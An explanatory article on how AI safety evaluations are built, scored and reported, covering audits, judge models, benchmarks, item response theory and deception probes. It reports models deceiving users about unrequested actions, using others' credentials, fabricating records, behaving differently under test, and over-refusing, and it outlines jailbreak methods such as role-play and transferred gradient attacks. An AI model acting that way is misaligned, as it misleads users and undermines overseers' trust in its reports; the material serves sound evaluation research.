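Anthropic advises testers to start with a wide list of possible behaviours, including some that don't yet seem plausible, and to draft rough seeds for the promising ones. Testers then try the drafts on a few models. Older models can be useful because they misbehave more readily, which helps show whether a seed can bring out the behaviour. People then read the transcripts and revise the seed wherever the auditor strayed. Vague seeds are a particular problem because the auditor fills the gaps with unrealistic details. A kiosk seed that included a named town,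 a landlord and a date for signing the lease would leave the auditor less to invent.

In the published comparison, Anthropic ran each target on 181 seeds with each of two auditor models, which produced 362 transcripts per target. Three judge models from three companies then scored every transcript, for 1,086 scorings per target. The judges rated each transcript from 0 to 1 on a range of dimensions, such as deceiving the user or taking drastic action without being asked.

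Each average depends on how many of the seeds concern that behaviour, so it is easy to misread as a rate. Suppose that ten of the 181 seeds concern flattery, and that a target scores 0.8 on each of those ten and 0 on the rest. Its average for flattery is 0.044. If Anthropic added ten more flattery seeds and the target scored 0.8 on those too, the average would rise to 0.084, though the model had not changed. Anthropic therefore advises readers to compare different models' scores on the same dimension and not to read much into the absolute values. It also turned off extended reasoning in its own and OpenAI's models to get a wider range of behaviour, so the scores may not apply to those models with reasoning on.

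A high score is mainly a reason to read the transcripts. Grok 4, a model from xAI, scored high for deceiving users, and the transcripts showed a pattern of taking actions nobody had requested, then misrepresenting them when questioned. A tester could not have seen the misrepresentation without asking a follow-up question about the action. All the models compared here are now old, so the comparison illustrates the method but is not a guide to current products.

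These audits look for the worst a model might do. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in a 2025 exchange, it said it wanted to understand the most concerning actions the models might attempt if given the chance, not to estimate how likely such chances were in real life. Similarly, a developer might learn from the kiosk audit that a model can be pushed into flattery, but not how many kiosk owners would push it.

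Bloom, another Anthropic tool, starts from one named behaviour and generates the scenarios itself. Given a description of flattery about bad business plans, it might produce a taxi firm in a village of 90 people and an app that loses money on every sale. Bloom is better suited to studying a known problem in many settings, while Petri's hand-written seeds are better suited to discovering which of many possible problems a model has. Any rate Bloom reports depends on the scenarios it generates. If most of the business plans are absurd, even a model with a strong tendency to flatter may criticise them, so somebody needs to read a sample before trusting the figure.

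Automation also lets developers search for attacks on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an automated system to match or exceed the combined findings of its bug-bounty participants, who earn rewards for jailbreaks.

### Anthropic's recommendations of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published advice on designing, running and reporting safety evaluations, based on its own experience. Much of it concerns conversation, because people obtain harmful information by escalating gradually, and a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth", according to the advice as quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

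Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a romance scam, in which the user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they can reveal a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends simulated users that respond to the answers of the system being tested, so the conversation can develop differently each time.

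Simulated users have their own faults, however. Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer* reports on a Carnegie Mellon study that compared the conversations of 451 people, who played customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, with those of 31 simulators. Short messages made up 29% of the people's turns but 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for the people. The customer-service models under test scored higher with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people.

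The article also describes a study by Liang Chen, who examined 2,790 conversations in which an AI agent had tried to sell real people the services of a Chinese matchmaking company. Chen gave simulators the same conversation histories and compared their next replies with the real ones. Among customers who didn't buy, 25.1% of the real responses showed resistance, against 13.5% of the simulated ones. Telling the simulators that they could lose interest made them more resistant when playing any customer, including those who would have bought.

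A simulated kiosk owner might therefore accept the bad news too gracefully. Real owners may sulk, change the subject or stop replying, and a model that copes well with a polite simulated owner may flatter a difficult real one. In separate guidance on evaluations, Anthropic recommends stating how simulated behaviour may differ from real behaviour and checking it against real use where possible.

Another recommendation is to fail the whole conversation if any reply is inappropriate. This makes sense for harmful information, because the user keeps it even if the model refuses the next request. The standard is strict, especially for long conversations. If each reply independently has a 99% chance of being acceptable, a conversation of five replies passes 95% of the time and one of 20 replies passes 82% of the time. Real replies are not independent, since one mistake can lead to another, but longer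 conversations are still more likely to fail. Comparing two models' pass rates therefore requires checking that their conversations were about equally long.

The rule needs adjusting for flattery, because a model might praise the kiosk in its first reply, before it has the figures, and correct itself in the second. The brief could exempt replies that come before the figures, or count only the final advice to the owner. The testers should choose between these options before they see any results.

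Anthropic wants developers to count needless refusals as well as harmful compliance. A model that refuses everything would pass every test of harmful compliance but be useless. It could also do harm, because refusing to engage with somebody who is suicidal leaves that person without help. Similarly, a model could pass the kiosk test by condemning every plan, so the test needs to include some good plans and check that the model can tell them from bad ones. At 45 cups a day, for example, the same kiosk brings in £2,925 a month and makes £525 before wages, so a reply that calls the plan a certain loss is wrong.

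Ryan's closing priorities are to define what to measure before testing, validate AI graders against human judgement, and report uncertainty. Validating the graders has the widest consequences for conversational tests, because hardly anyone can afford to have experts read tens of thousands of transcripts.

### How judge models err

According to Anthropic's advice, as reported by Business Standard, judge models may miss harmful information or favour longer answers and models from their own company. A judge may also pass a dangerous reply because it includes a warning. In the kiosk case, a judge could wrongly count "every business has risks" as a warning about the loss, even if the reply then helps the man resign.

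The number of criteria can also affect the verdict. *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem et al., 2026) describes a reply to a user who asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The reply says it generally is, recommends trying it for a few weeks and doesn't suggest seeing a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked the reply against a single rule on regulated advice, but found none when it used OpenAI's much longer set of rules, which includes that one. Such inconsistencies increased with the size of the ruleset in all the models tested, and the judges almost always erred towards leniency.

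Liao and colleagues found that training the judge further and making the rules clearer reliably helped, but prompting judges to reason in a structured way did not. They tested verdicts on rules, but judges that score a conversation on 30 dimensions at once might have the same weakness. Testers can check this by rescoring some transcripts on one dimension at a time.

Repeating a judge model's verdict is a poor check of whether it is correct. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated airline and shopping tasks in which a model could change records in a database. A judge model gave the same verdict on repetition 98.2% of the time, but it agreed only 56.2% of the time with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final state of the database with the correct one. In 11 cases the tested model had made a change that the rules prohibited. The judge passed at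 least ten of them, and a stronger judge passed six. A simple program that compared the expected changes with the actual ones caught all 11.

Eleven cases are few, but they suggest using a plain check wherever there is something definite to check. The kiosk test allows this only in part. A program could search the replies for "£450", but the tester needs a reader of some kind to recognise a reply that correctly tells the owner he must sell 37 cups a day to break even.

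To validate a judge, people label a sample of transcripts without seeing its verdicts, and the tester compares the two sets of labels. The obvious measure is the percentage on which they agree, which can be very misleading when failures are rare. Suppose experts read 100 kiosk conversations and find flattery in ten:

| | Experts: flattery | Experts: no flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: flattery | 4 | 2 |
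| Judge: no flattery | 6 | 88 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 92 of the 100 but misses six of the ten failures. A judge that always answered "no flattery" would agree on 90.

Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for this purpose, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement to expect if the judge and the experts kept their overall proportions but assigned labels independently. In the table, p_o is 0.92 and p_e is 0.10 × 0.06 + 0.90 × 0.94, or 0.852. Kappa is then about 0.46, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The judge that never reads anything scores 0.

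Kappa still mixes two kinds of error, so it is better to report them separately. Here the judge recognises 40% of real failures and raises a false alarm on about 2% of good conversations. With these two rates, a tester can correct the judge's count on a larger set of transcripts by rearranging the formula for the expected measured rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the judge finds flattery in 12% of the conversations with another model, the corrected estimate is about 26%. The correction assumes that the judge errs equally often on both models, which Chouldechova and colleagues warned against taking for granted. It also relies on too few labeled failures. The judge recognized four out of ten, which is compatible with a true recognition rate from about 12% to 74%, so the experts would need to label many more failures before anyone relied on the 26%.

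Experts may also disagree with each other. If two experts often label the same conversations differently, the criteria usually need revising before anyone blames the judge. In the guidance on evaluations quoted earlier, Anthropic also advises testers to report the agreement between judges and experts, consider a judge other than the model under test, and read some transcripts themselves.

### What developers publish

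Developers report many of their results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers two versions of one model; Fable has the stricter safeguards. Results on Anthropic's standard safety evaluations, which cover prohibited uses, users' wellbeing and bias, were mixed compared with the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic also acknowledges that Fable's filters will continue to block some harmless requests in areas such as cybersecurity, as a precaution. A needless-refusal rate for the model alone would exclude these blocked requests, although users would see little difference between a block by the filters and a refusal by the model.

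Anthropic's pre-release safety tests include both requests that clearly violate its policies and long conversations. The two kinds of test produce different evidence, as Anthropic's account of its work on suicide and self-harm shows. In the single-turn tests, the Claude 4.5 models, now several generations old, responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of clearly risky requests and refused at most 0.075% of harmless ones.

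In the multi-turn part, the scorer looks at whether the model asks clarifying questions, offers sources of help without being overbearing, and avoids both refusing too much and saying too much. These judgements are harder than deciding whether a single reply is a refusal. For example, whether a third mention of a helpline is overbearing depends on how the user took the first two, and two people could easily disagree about it. The reader of a card therefore needs to know how well the scorer agreed with experts on these conversations, not just on the single-turn items.

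Small differences between published percentages also need careful interpretation. Opus 4.5 scored 98.6% on the risky single-turn requests and Sonnet 4.5 scored 98.7%. If each figure came from 1,000 independent requests, its margin of error would be about 0.7 percentage points either way, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Adaptive audits are even harder for outsiders to compare. OpenAI's cards for GPT-6.2 describe fixed tests of whether the model gets round restrictions, misleads users, takes improper actions or carries out unauthorised requests from other agents. The company also gives auditor agents considerable computing power to alter tasks, observe the model's response and adapt the next attempt. OpenAI has described some of their findings, such as models that used other people's credentials or made up replacements for lost records without telling the user, and it plans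 to publish more. It has not said how many attempts it took to produce these examples, so they show that the failures can occur but not how hard they were to find.

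## The case for static tests

If two companies run adaptive audits and one reports three serious failures while the other reports nine, the difference may come from the models, the auditors, the time they spent or what they counted as serious. A static test in which both models answer the same 1,000 prompts and the same judge scores the replies rules out most of these explanations. Anyone who has the prompts and the scoring rule can also repeat the test and catch mistakes in it.

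Testing the old and new versions of a model on the same prompts makes it easier to tell whether the new one is safer. Suppose the old version gives unsafe replies to 40 prompts out of 1,000 and the new version to 25. If the testers had drawn a separate 1,000 prompts for each version, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time between two equally safe models. With the same prompts, the testers can set aside those that both versions passed or both failed. Say both versions failed on 20 prompts, only the old one failed on another 20, and only the new one failed on five. If the versions were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 20 to five would occur about 0.4% of the time, so the same totals give much stronger evidence of improvement.

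### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model fails on a share p of all the prompts in some population, and the testers draw n of them independently at random. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Independent tests, no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
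| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 12,000 | 0.025% |
| 3,000,000 | One in a million |

The formula works for conversations as well as for single prompts. But conversations take longer to run and score, so testers usually have fewer of them. Even 100 conversations without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 3%. Testers can still calculate an upper bound after a single failure. One failure in 1,000 prompts raises it from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

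The bound holds only for the population that the testers sampled. A clean result on 1,000 short questions in English puts no bound on the failure rate in Welsh, or in the fortieth message of a conversation with a lonely teenager. Many benchmarks have no such population, because their designers wrote or collected the prompts instead of sampling them at random. The bound then applies only to an imaginary population of similar prompts.

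The prompts must also be independent. If a test consists of 100 requests with ten wordings each, and a model that refuses one wording always refuses the other nine, the testers have 100 independent results, not 1,000, and the bound is 3%. In practice, results for different wordings of a request agree only partly, so the right bound lies between 0.3% and 3%.

NIST, the American standards agency, has published a statistical method for analysing benchmark results in a report called AI 800-3. According to the blog Future Ethics, the report distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its "generalized accuracy" on the wider class of questions they represent, two measures that evaluators often confuse. The method, a generalised linear mixed model, estimates how much the questions differ in difficulty and how much a model's answers to the same question vary between tries.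 NIST applied it to 22 models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

### Why a search gives no such rate

A red-teamer who gets a prohibited answer on the twentieth attempt and stops has not measured a failure rate of 5%. The attempts were not independent draws from one population, so there is no single rate to estimate. Even if they had been, the result would be compatible with any rate from about 0.1% to 18%.

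An adaptive search doesn't produce a meaningful failure rate. The tester writes the nineteenth message because the eighteenth reply looked promising, so the chance of success changes with every attempt. The messages also don't represent what any group of users would send. The result depends on the tester's skill too, and another tester might have succeeded on the third attempt or given up after 50.

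Testers can get a rate by treating each whole search as one trial. If 100 testers with similar skills have an hour each and none succeeds, the chance that such a tester succeeds within an hour is probably below 3%. This figure is useful, but it requires fixed rules about who searches, for how long and what counts as success. It also takes 100 hours of skilled work for each model.

### Comparing attack success rates

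Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together justify comparing attack success rates. "Conceptual coherence" requires the two rates to estimate quantities worth comparing, and "measurement validity" requires each rate to be a good measure of its quantity. They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial that compares survival after two years on a new treatment with survival after three years on the old one, which would be unfair however many patients took part. Comparing the best of 392 attempts with a single attempt is unfair for the same reason.

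To meet the first condition, they want studies to define what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacks represent, and what resources and information the attacker has. The studies they reviewed often defined the success rate ambiguously and left its calculation out of the published code. Researchers can rarely correct this afterwards unless they kept detailed records.

The second condition fails if the supposedly harmful prompts are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues borrowed 160 prompts for their Llama 2 experiment and found among them a request for tips on using adult dating apps and a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. They judged one of the ten prompts on political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. The original study had reported success rates above 0.80 in this category and treated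 them as a sign that the models' restrictions were failing.

Those 160 prompts were a fixed list, so writing questions in advance does not guarantee good ones. But because the list was public, other researchers could read every prompt, dispute it and run it again. To check an interactive test this way, they would need all the transcripts, and even then, following the same instructions with another model would not give it the same test.

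In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six red-teaming exercises, mostly by companies, and 104 research papers. They found that practice varied widely, with no agreed definition of red teaming and no standard for reporting it. Crowdworkers and visitors to public events had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two of the exercises lasted six or seven months before the model's release. Because the sessions were short, some crowdworkers returned repeatedly to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce. Only three of the six exercises led to published specific examples, and none led to a decision to withhold the model.

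Company practice may have improved since 2024, but the inconsistencies make those earlier exercises nearly useless for comparing models. The exercises were still useful for finding faults. Feffer and colleagues report that in all six, red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise exempt red teaming from their criticism when it is meant to produce examples rather than numbers.

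### AILuminate

AILuminate is a family of safety benchmarks from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. Its safety benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts in each supported language, half of them public for practice and half private for the official test. The prompts cover 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and privacy violations. The system being tested replies once to each prompt, and a group of judge models decides whether the reply violates a written standard.

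The grades below the top one compare a model with a reference system. A model with more than three times as many violating replies as the reference gets "Poor", and one with less than half as many gets "Very Good". The top grade, "Excellent", requires that fewer than 0.1% of replies violate the standard. According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, no system earned that grade on version 1.0 of the safety benchmark.

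The 12,000 official prompts are enough to make the top grade statistically meaningful. If the prompts are independent and the judges are perfect, a model could give six violating replies and the 95% upper bound on its violation rate would still be just below 0.1%. But even judges that wrongly marked only one safe reply in 1,000 as violating would produce about 12 false violations, enough to deny the grade to a model whose replies were all safe.

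Private prompts protect against contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include the test. This can happen without cheating, because benchmarks circulate on the web and companies train models on web text. A contaminated model may have learned to refuse the exact wording of a test prompt while still answering a paraphrase. But secrecy also means that outsiders can't check the private prompts as Chouldechova and colleagues checked the 160, or repeat the official test themselves.

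By October 2026 the safety benchmark had reached version 1.4, which Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, use as the baseline for a related test of jailbreaks. They gave eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests directly, then gave them the same requests again after applying known jailbreak techniques such as role-play. The judges and criteria stayed the same. The main result is the "resilience gap":

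RG = (share of acceptable replies to plain requests) − (share of acceptable replies under attack)

On average, unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap was about 21 points for the three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer, so the average for the five larger models can hardly have changed. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to the plain requests. By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* had reported that on AILuminate, safety fell under attack in all models tested.

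Maple and colleagues do not assume that the three models are robust, because a model may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside is harmless, or may not understand the disguised request. The judges also tended to label safe replies as unsafe. The researchers chose the 264 requests partly based on how models responded to them, so the 11.08% does not estimate how often these models fail on AILuminate as a whole.

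The jailbreak benchmark answers several objections to attack success rates because it tests every model with the same requests and attacks. Maple and colleagues withhold the attack prompts for safety and to stop developers from tuning models to them, though authorised auditors can examine the evidence. Both benchmarks consist of single messages and replies. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, argues that AILuminate and similar benchmarks therefore understate the risk from persistent attackers. Testers can settle this only by running single-message and multi-turn tests on the same models.

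A fixed benchmark can at least improve between versions because critics can point to specific defects. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the designers of an early MLCommons benchmark, version 0.5, listed problems that could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked to correct them for the later AILuminate benchmark.

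### Official guidance on benchmarks

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published draft guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is voluntary guidance for technical staff who test language models and AI agents. Its sections cover defining an evaluation's purpose and choosing benchmarks to suit it, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

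NIST acknowledges that static tests cannot meet every purpose of evaluation, but says they may be particularly useful to organisations that lack time, expertise or money. A hospital choosing between two chatbots can run a benchmark on both in an afternoon, but it would probably have to hire people to red-team them competently. NIST plans guidelines for other types of evaluation and asked commenters when benchmarks are more or less useful than the alternatives.

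NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, also covered only part of the subject in its July 2026 advice on good practice. The advice excludes the design of new evaluations, the interpretation of results, and red teaming, including the kinds that testers can automate. Official advice is therefore more developed for running existing tests than for judging what the results mean.

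NIST has also started a testing programme with data that developers cannot see in advance. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it will begin with models that process both images and text. Like AILuminate's private prompts, the hidden data protects against contamination, but outsiders must trust whoever holds it.

### Item response theory

Giving every model every question can be wasteful. In the set of 50 loss-making business plans from the kiosk example, nearly every model might criticise a plan to sell ice in Antarctica, so the replies would hardly help a tester rank them. A plausible café plan from a tearful owner would help more. Examination boards have long used item response theory to measure how well each question separates candidates.

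In its two-parameter form, the theory gives each question j a difficulty b_j and a discrimination a_j, and each model m a position θ_m on the same scale. For a safety test, the probability of a safe reply is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_j(θ_m − b_j)))

A model whose position equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of replying safely. A model one unit higher has a 73% chance if the question's discrimination is 1 and a 95% chance if it is 3, so a question with higher discrimination separates the two models more sharply. Statisticians estimate the positions, difficulties and discriminations together from a table of which models replied safely to which questions.

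The theory also gives the amount of information that a question provides about a model's position:

I = a_j² × P × (1 − P)

For a given discrimination, a question provides the most information when P, the model's chance of passing it, is 0.5. At a discrimination of 1, such a question provides 0.25 units of information, while one that the model has a 99% chance of passing provides about 0.01. A tester would need about 25 of the easier questions to learn as much as from one of the harder ones.

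In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) used item response theory to shorten six safety benchmarks. They estimated the questions' difficulty and discrimination from one group of models, then tested ten other models. For each one, a program picked the most informative question, recorded whether the reply was safe, updated its estimate of the model's position and picked again. The choice of questions is interactive, but all the questions existed before the test began.

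The researchers measured success by the rank correlation between the models' order on the short test and their order on the full benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same.

| Benchmark | Questions in full | Adaptive questions needed for a correlation of 0.90 | Correlation with the same number of random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
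| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Not reached with 3,000 | 0.97 |

The saving on AIR-Bench is large, but adapting did not help everywhere. On HarmBench, random questions worked just as well. On SafetyBench, about 556 random questions were enough for a correlation of 0.90, while the adaptive method had reached only 0.82 after 3,000. Spagliardi and colleagues also built short fixed lists of questions that can be given to every model. The best of their list-building methods based on the theory still shortened AIR-Bench by 99.8%, and the other benchmarks on which the comparison was meaningful by 80% to 92%. A fixed list is less accurate at very short lengths, but it keeps the main advantage of a static test, which is that all models answer the same questions.

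A short test that ranks models well may be a poor measure of how often they fail. Even if a model replied safely to all six prompts in a random sample, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 39%. Developers could use the short test to find the safest of their versions, but a regulator would still need thousands of prompts to be assured that failures are rare. Spagliardi and colleagues add that estimates of a question's difficulty depend on the models that supplied the data, so they may need updating as models change.

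### Saturation and the influence of capability

A benchmark is saturated when so many models score near the maximum that it no longer separates them. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of the 77 models that Spagliardi and colleagues studied gave safe replies more than 95% of the time. Item response theory spread these 67 models over nearly five units of its scale. Counting failures would also show a large difference, since a score of 0.957 on 1,000 questions means 43 unsafe replies and a score of 0.999 means one. Neither method is much help in ranking two models that each failed once.

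Putting all models on one scale also assumes that safety is a single trait. Spagliardi and colleagues doubt this, because a model may refuse direct requests for harmful information but still follow malicious instructions hidden in a document. The scale might also measure general capability instead of safety. Cisco cites meta-analyses that found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. A more capable model may do better on a safety test because it understands complicated questions better, so scores could rise through ordinary progress, with no extra work on safety.

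The biology part of WMDP uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge that could be relevant to biological weapons. A correct answer counts as unsafe, so capability lowers a model's safety score, and a model that lacks this knowledge looks safe.

Static tests make this problem fairly easy to detect. When many models have answered the same questions, a researcher can compare their safety scores with their scores on general benchmarks. If the correlation is 0.9, capability accounts for 81% of the variation in the safety scores, and a buyer learns little more from them than from the general benchmarks. Conversational tests may have the same problem, but few sets of conversations cover enough models under the same conditions to check.

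### Fresh questions

Testers can counter contamination and saturation by writing new questions for each round. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) automated this for tests of safety, privacy, false statements and needless refusals. For the safety test, a language model writes harmful requests based on a database of real incidents involving AI. Automatic checks remove requests that are off topic or lack a reliable label. A small panel of models answers the rest, and their results guide the next round towards questions that are neither too easy nor too hard. A program then selects from the resulting pool questions that are difficult, that different models answer differently, and that are unlike one another and those in the older benchmark.

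Changing the questions could make results from different rounds impossible to compare, so Deniz and colleagues generated each test three times. The three versions of the safety test put about 97% of pairs of models in the same order. For the test of false statements, the figure was lower, at about 87%, because most of the scores were close together.

The researchers then compared how the new safety test and an older static one ranked models. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a Kendall's τ of −0.016 (1 means identical rankings, about 0 unrelated and −1 opposite). For instance, Llama 3.3 70B scored 93.8% on the old test and 51.7% on the new one, while Qwen 3.5 27B scored 85.6% on the old test and 99.1% on the new one.

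Deniz and colleagues traced most of this result to the way the old score was calculated, so it is weaker evidence against static tests than it first appears. The old score averaged nine tests, of which seven measured whether models refused harmful requests and two measured whether their output contained harmful language. The two kinds of test tended to rank models in opposite ways, so averaging them cancelled out much of the information. With only the seven refusal tests, τ rose to 0.670, which means that the old and new tests agreed on about five pairs of models in six. Reporting the two kinds of test separately would therefore have corrected much of the error without adding any questions.

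The lower scores on the new test also don't prove contamination. The selection program favours difficult questions, so scores would probably fall even if no model had ever seen the old ones. To measure contamination, a researcher would need new questions as difficult as the old ones were for models that had never seen them.

The new test revealed a difference that saturation had hidden. Larger models are usually more capable, but in Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, the 27-billion-parameter version had a lower safety score (85.5%) than the one-billion-parameter version (93.8%). The gap was 8.3 points, compared with 1.1 points on the old test. On separate examples, the larger model often began with an ethical warning and then supplied the harmful content in full.

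Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, take a different approach, called Dynamic Boundary Evaluation. They look for questions that a model passes about half the time, which are the most informative according to item response theory. They use a simpler version of the theory in which all questions have the same discrimination. To fix each question's difficulty, they had nine reference models answer it 40 times. They kept questions that at least one of the nine passed between 20% and 80% of the time.

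A new model first answers questions from this bank. If it proves much safer or less safe than all nine reference models, few of the questions are informative, so a program writes more. It combines a plain request with devices such as role-play, tries the result on the new model and gives it a reward of

r = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

where p is the share of tries that the model passes. A jailbreak program would aim for a p of 0, but this one aims for 0.5. The nine reference models then answer the new questions too, which puts them on the existing scale. The search is interactive, but what it adds to the bank is a set of fixed questions that testers can give to any later model.

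When Wang and colleagues left out any one of the nine reference models, no model's position on the scale changed by more than 0.082 units, or about two percentage points on a question that the model passes half the time. They then tried the method on five models from other families. When a model fell within the range of the reference models, the short adaptive test's estimate differed from the full bank's by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 units, depending on the subject.

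Outside that range, the short test could be badly wrong. It put Falcon-H1R-7B at 4.91 for refusing harmful requests, although the highest reference model was at about 1.05. The full bank gave 3.60, and adding new questions near the model's own level lowered the estimate to 3.28. If 3.28 is right, the model would pass only about 16% of the time on a question that the short test predicted it would pass half the time. Wang and colleagues caution that repeating a question 40 times reduces random error but does not remove bias in the judge or in the model that writes the questions.

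## The case for looking inside the model

A static test or conversation that finds no problems gives no assurance about inputs unlike the ones the tester tried. Casper and colleagues conclude that a rigorous audit requires access to the model's weights and the developer's documents as well as the model's outputs.

Advocates of inspection give other reasons besides the number of possible inputs. A developer who knows what the auditors will ask can train the model to answer those questions well without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors can't rely on a model's explanation of an answer, because it often doesn't match the process that produced the answer. An auditor who finds a fault from outside can recommend little except further training on the examples that exposed it, which may suppress the fault in those cases without removing its cause.

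Their most concrete evidence for the value of weights concerns attacks. Gradient-based attack programs often find inputs that look like gibberish, which a human tester would be very unlikely to type. By early 2024, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, had come from running such a program on an open-weight model and using the resulting strings on the closed models. Gradients are clearly useful, but outsiders could find some faults in a closed model without seeing its weights.

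A tester with access to the weights can also disturb the model's internal activity directly rather than through text. A model that still behaves safely under such disturbances will probably withstand attacks by ordinary input too, though the evidence Casper and colleagues cite for this comes from vision models.

Documents help auditors decide where to look. If the people who supplied training data all came from one narrow group, auditors can test for that group's biases. Researchers who searched widely used training sets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. If a developer shares its own test results, auditors can focus on what it hasn't tested.

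### Black-box access as the minimum

Cen and Alur compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its weights, and the trained model itself to find which an auditor needs most. The first three do not determine the model's behaviour, because developers who start from the same data or design can produce models that differ in accuracy or fairness. Since people will use the trained model, Cen and Alur treat black-box access to it as the minimum for a meaningful audit.

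One of their examples is Facebook's news feed. Around 2017, a formula for ranking posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists did not find until 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who read the formula in 2017 might have questioned it, but would have had to look at people's feeds to find out how it affected them.

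Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and they compare access to the weights to crash-testing the car and also inspecting every component. The comparison makes inspection seem somewhat more informative than it is, because a mechanic knows what a brake pad is for, but nobody knows what most of a language model's weights do.

Black-box audits also avoid exposing trade secrets, need less technical expertise, and still work after the developer changes the model's architecture. Cen and Alur add that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, but that guarantee doesn't hold if a model can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

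How much more access an auditor needs depends on the question. New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools for differences in selection rates between groups. An auditor can estimate those rates from outputs on a suitable set of applications, and Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than black-box access for this audit. An auditor can't tell from outputs alone what the developer intended or whether it followed good practice.

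They also point out that the legal presumption affects how much a developer will disclose. A developer gains by revealing as little as possible if the law presumes that its system complies until an auditor proves otherwise, but has a reason to open its records if the law presumes the opposite.

The positions in the two papers are therefore closer than their slogans suggest. Cen and Alur accept that auditors often need more than outputs, but think full access is often unnecessary, because an audit that works for many systems can't depend on the details of each. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have more access whenever an audit calls for closer scrutiny. The value of that access depends on how well inspection methods work.

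### Probes

A language model passes each token through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as its input. If h is the list of activations, a typical probe calculates

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where P is the estimated probability that the activity belongs to some category, and w and b are numbers that the tester fits to labelled examples. For the kiosk case, the tester might record the activations during 500 flattering replies and 500 frank ones, fit the probe, and check it on conversations about other businesses.

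Casper and colleagues illustrate the use of such classifiers with the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any collection of sample answers. But a capable model needs to keep track of what the user has told it, so the activations will nearly always contain this information, and finding it doesn't show that it affects the answer. Even if the classifier finds nothing, the model may still store the information in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

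In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues set a probe on Llama 3.3 70B so that it falsely flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies. At that setting, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies in their test scenarios. They still considered this too weak for a robust defence, and false alarms are one reason to agree. If a product writes a million replies a day and 100 are deceptive, the probe would catch nearly all 100 but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so somebody would have to read about 100 flagged replies to find each deceptive one.

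### Sparse autoencoders

To fit a probe, the tester must decide beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activity into parts without being told what the parts should be. It approximates the activations as

h ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_n d_n

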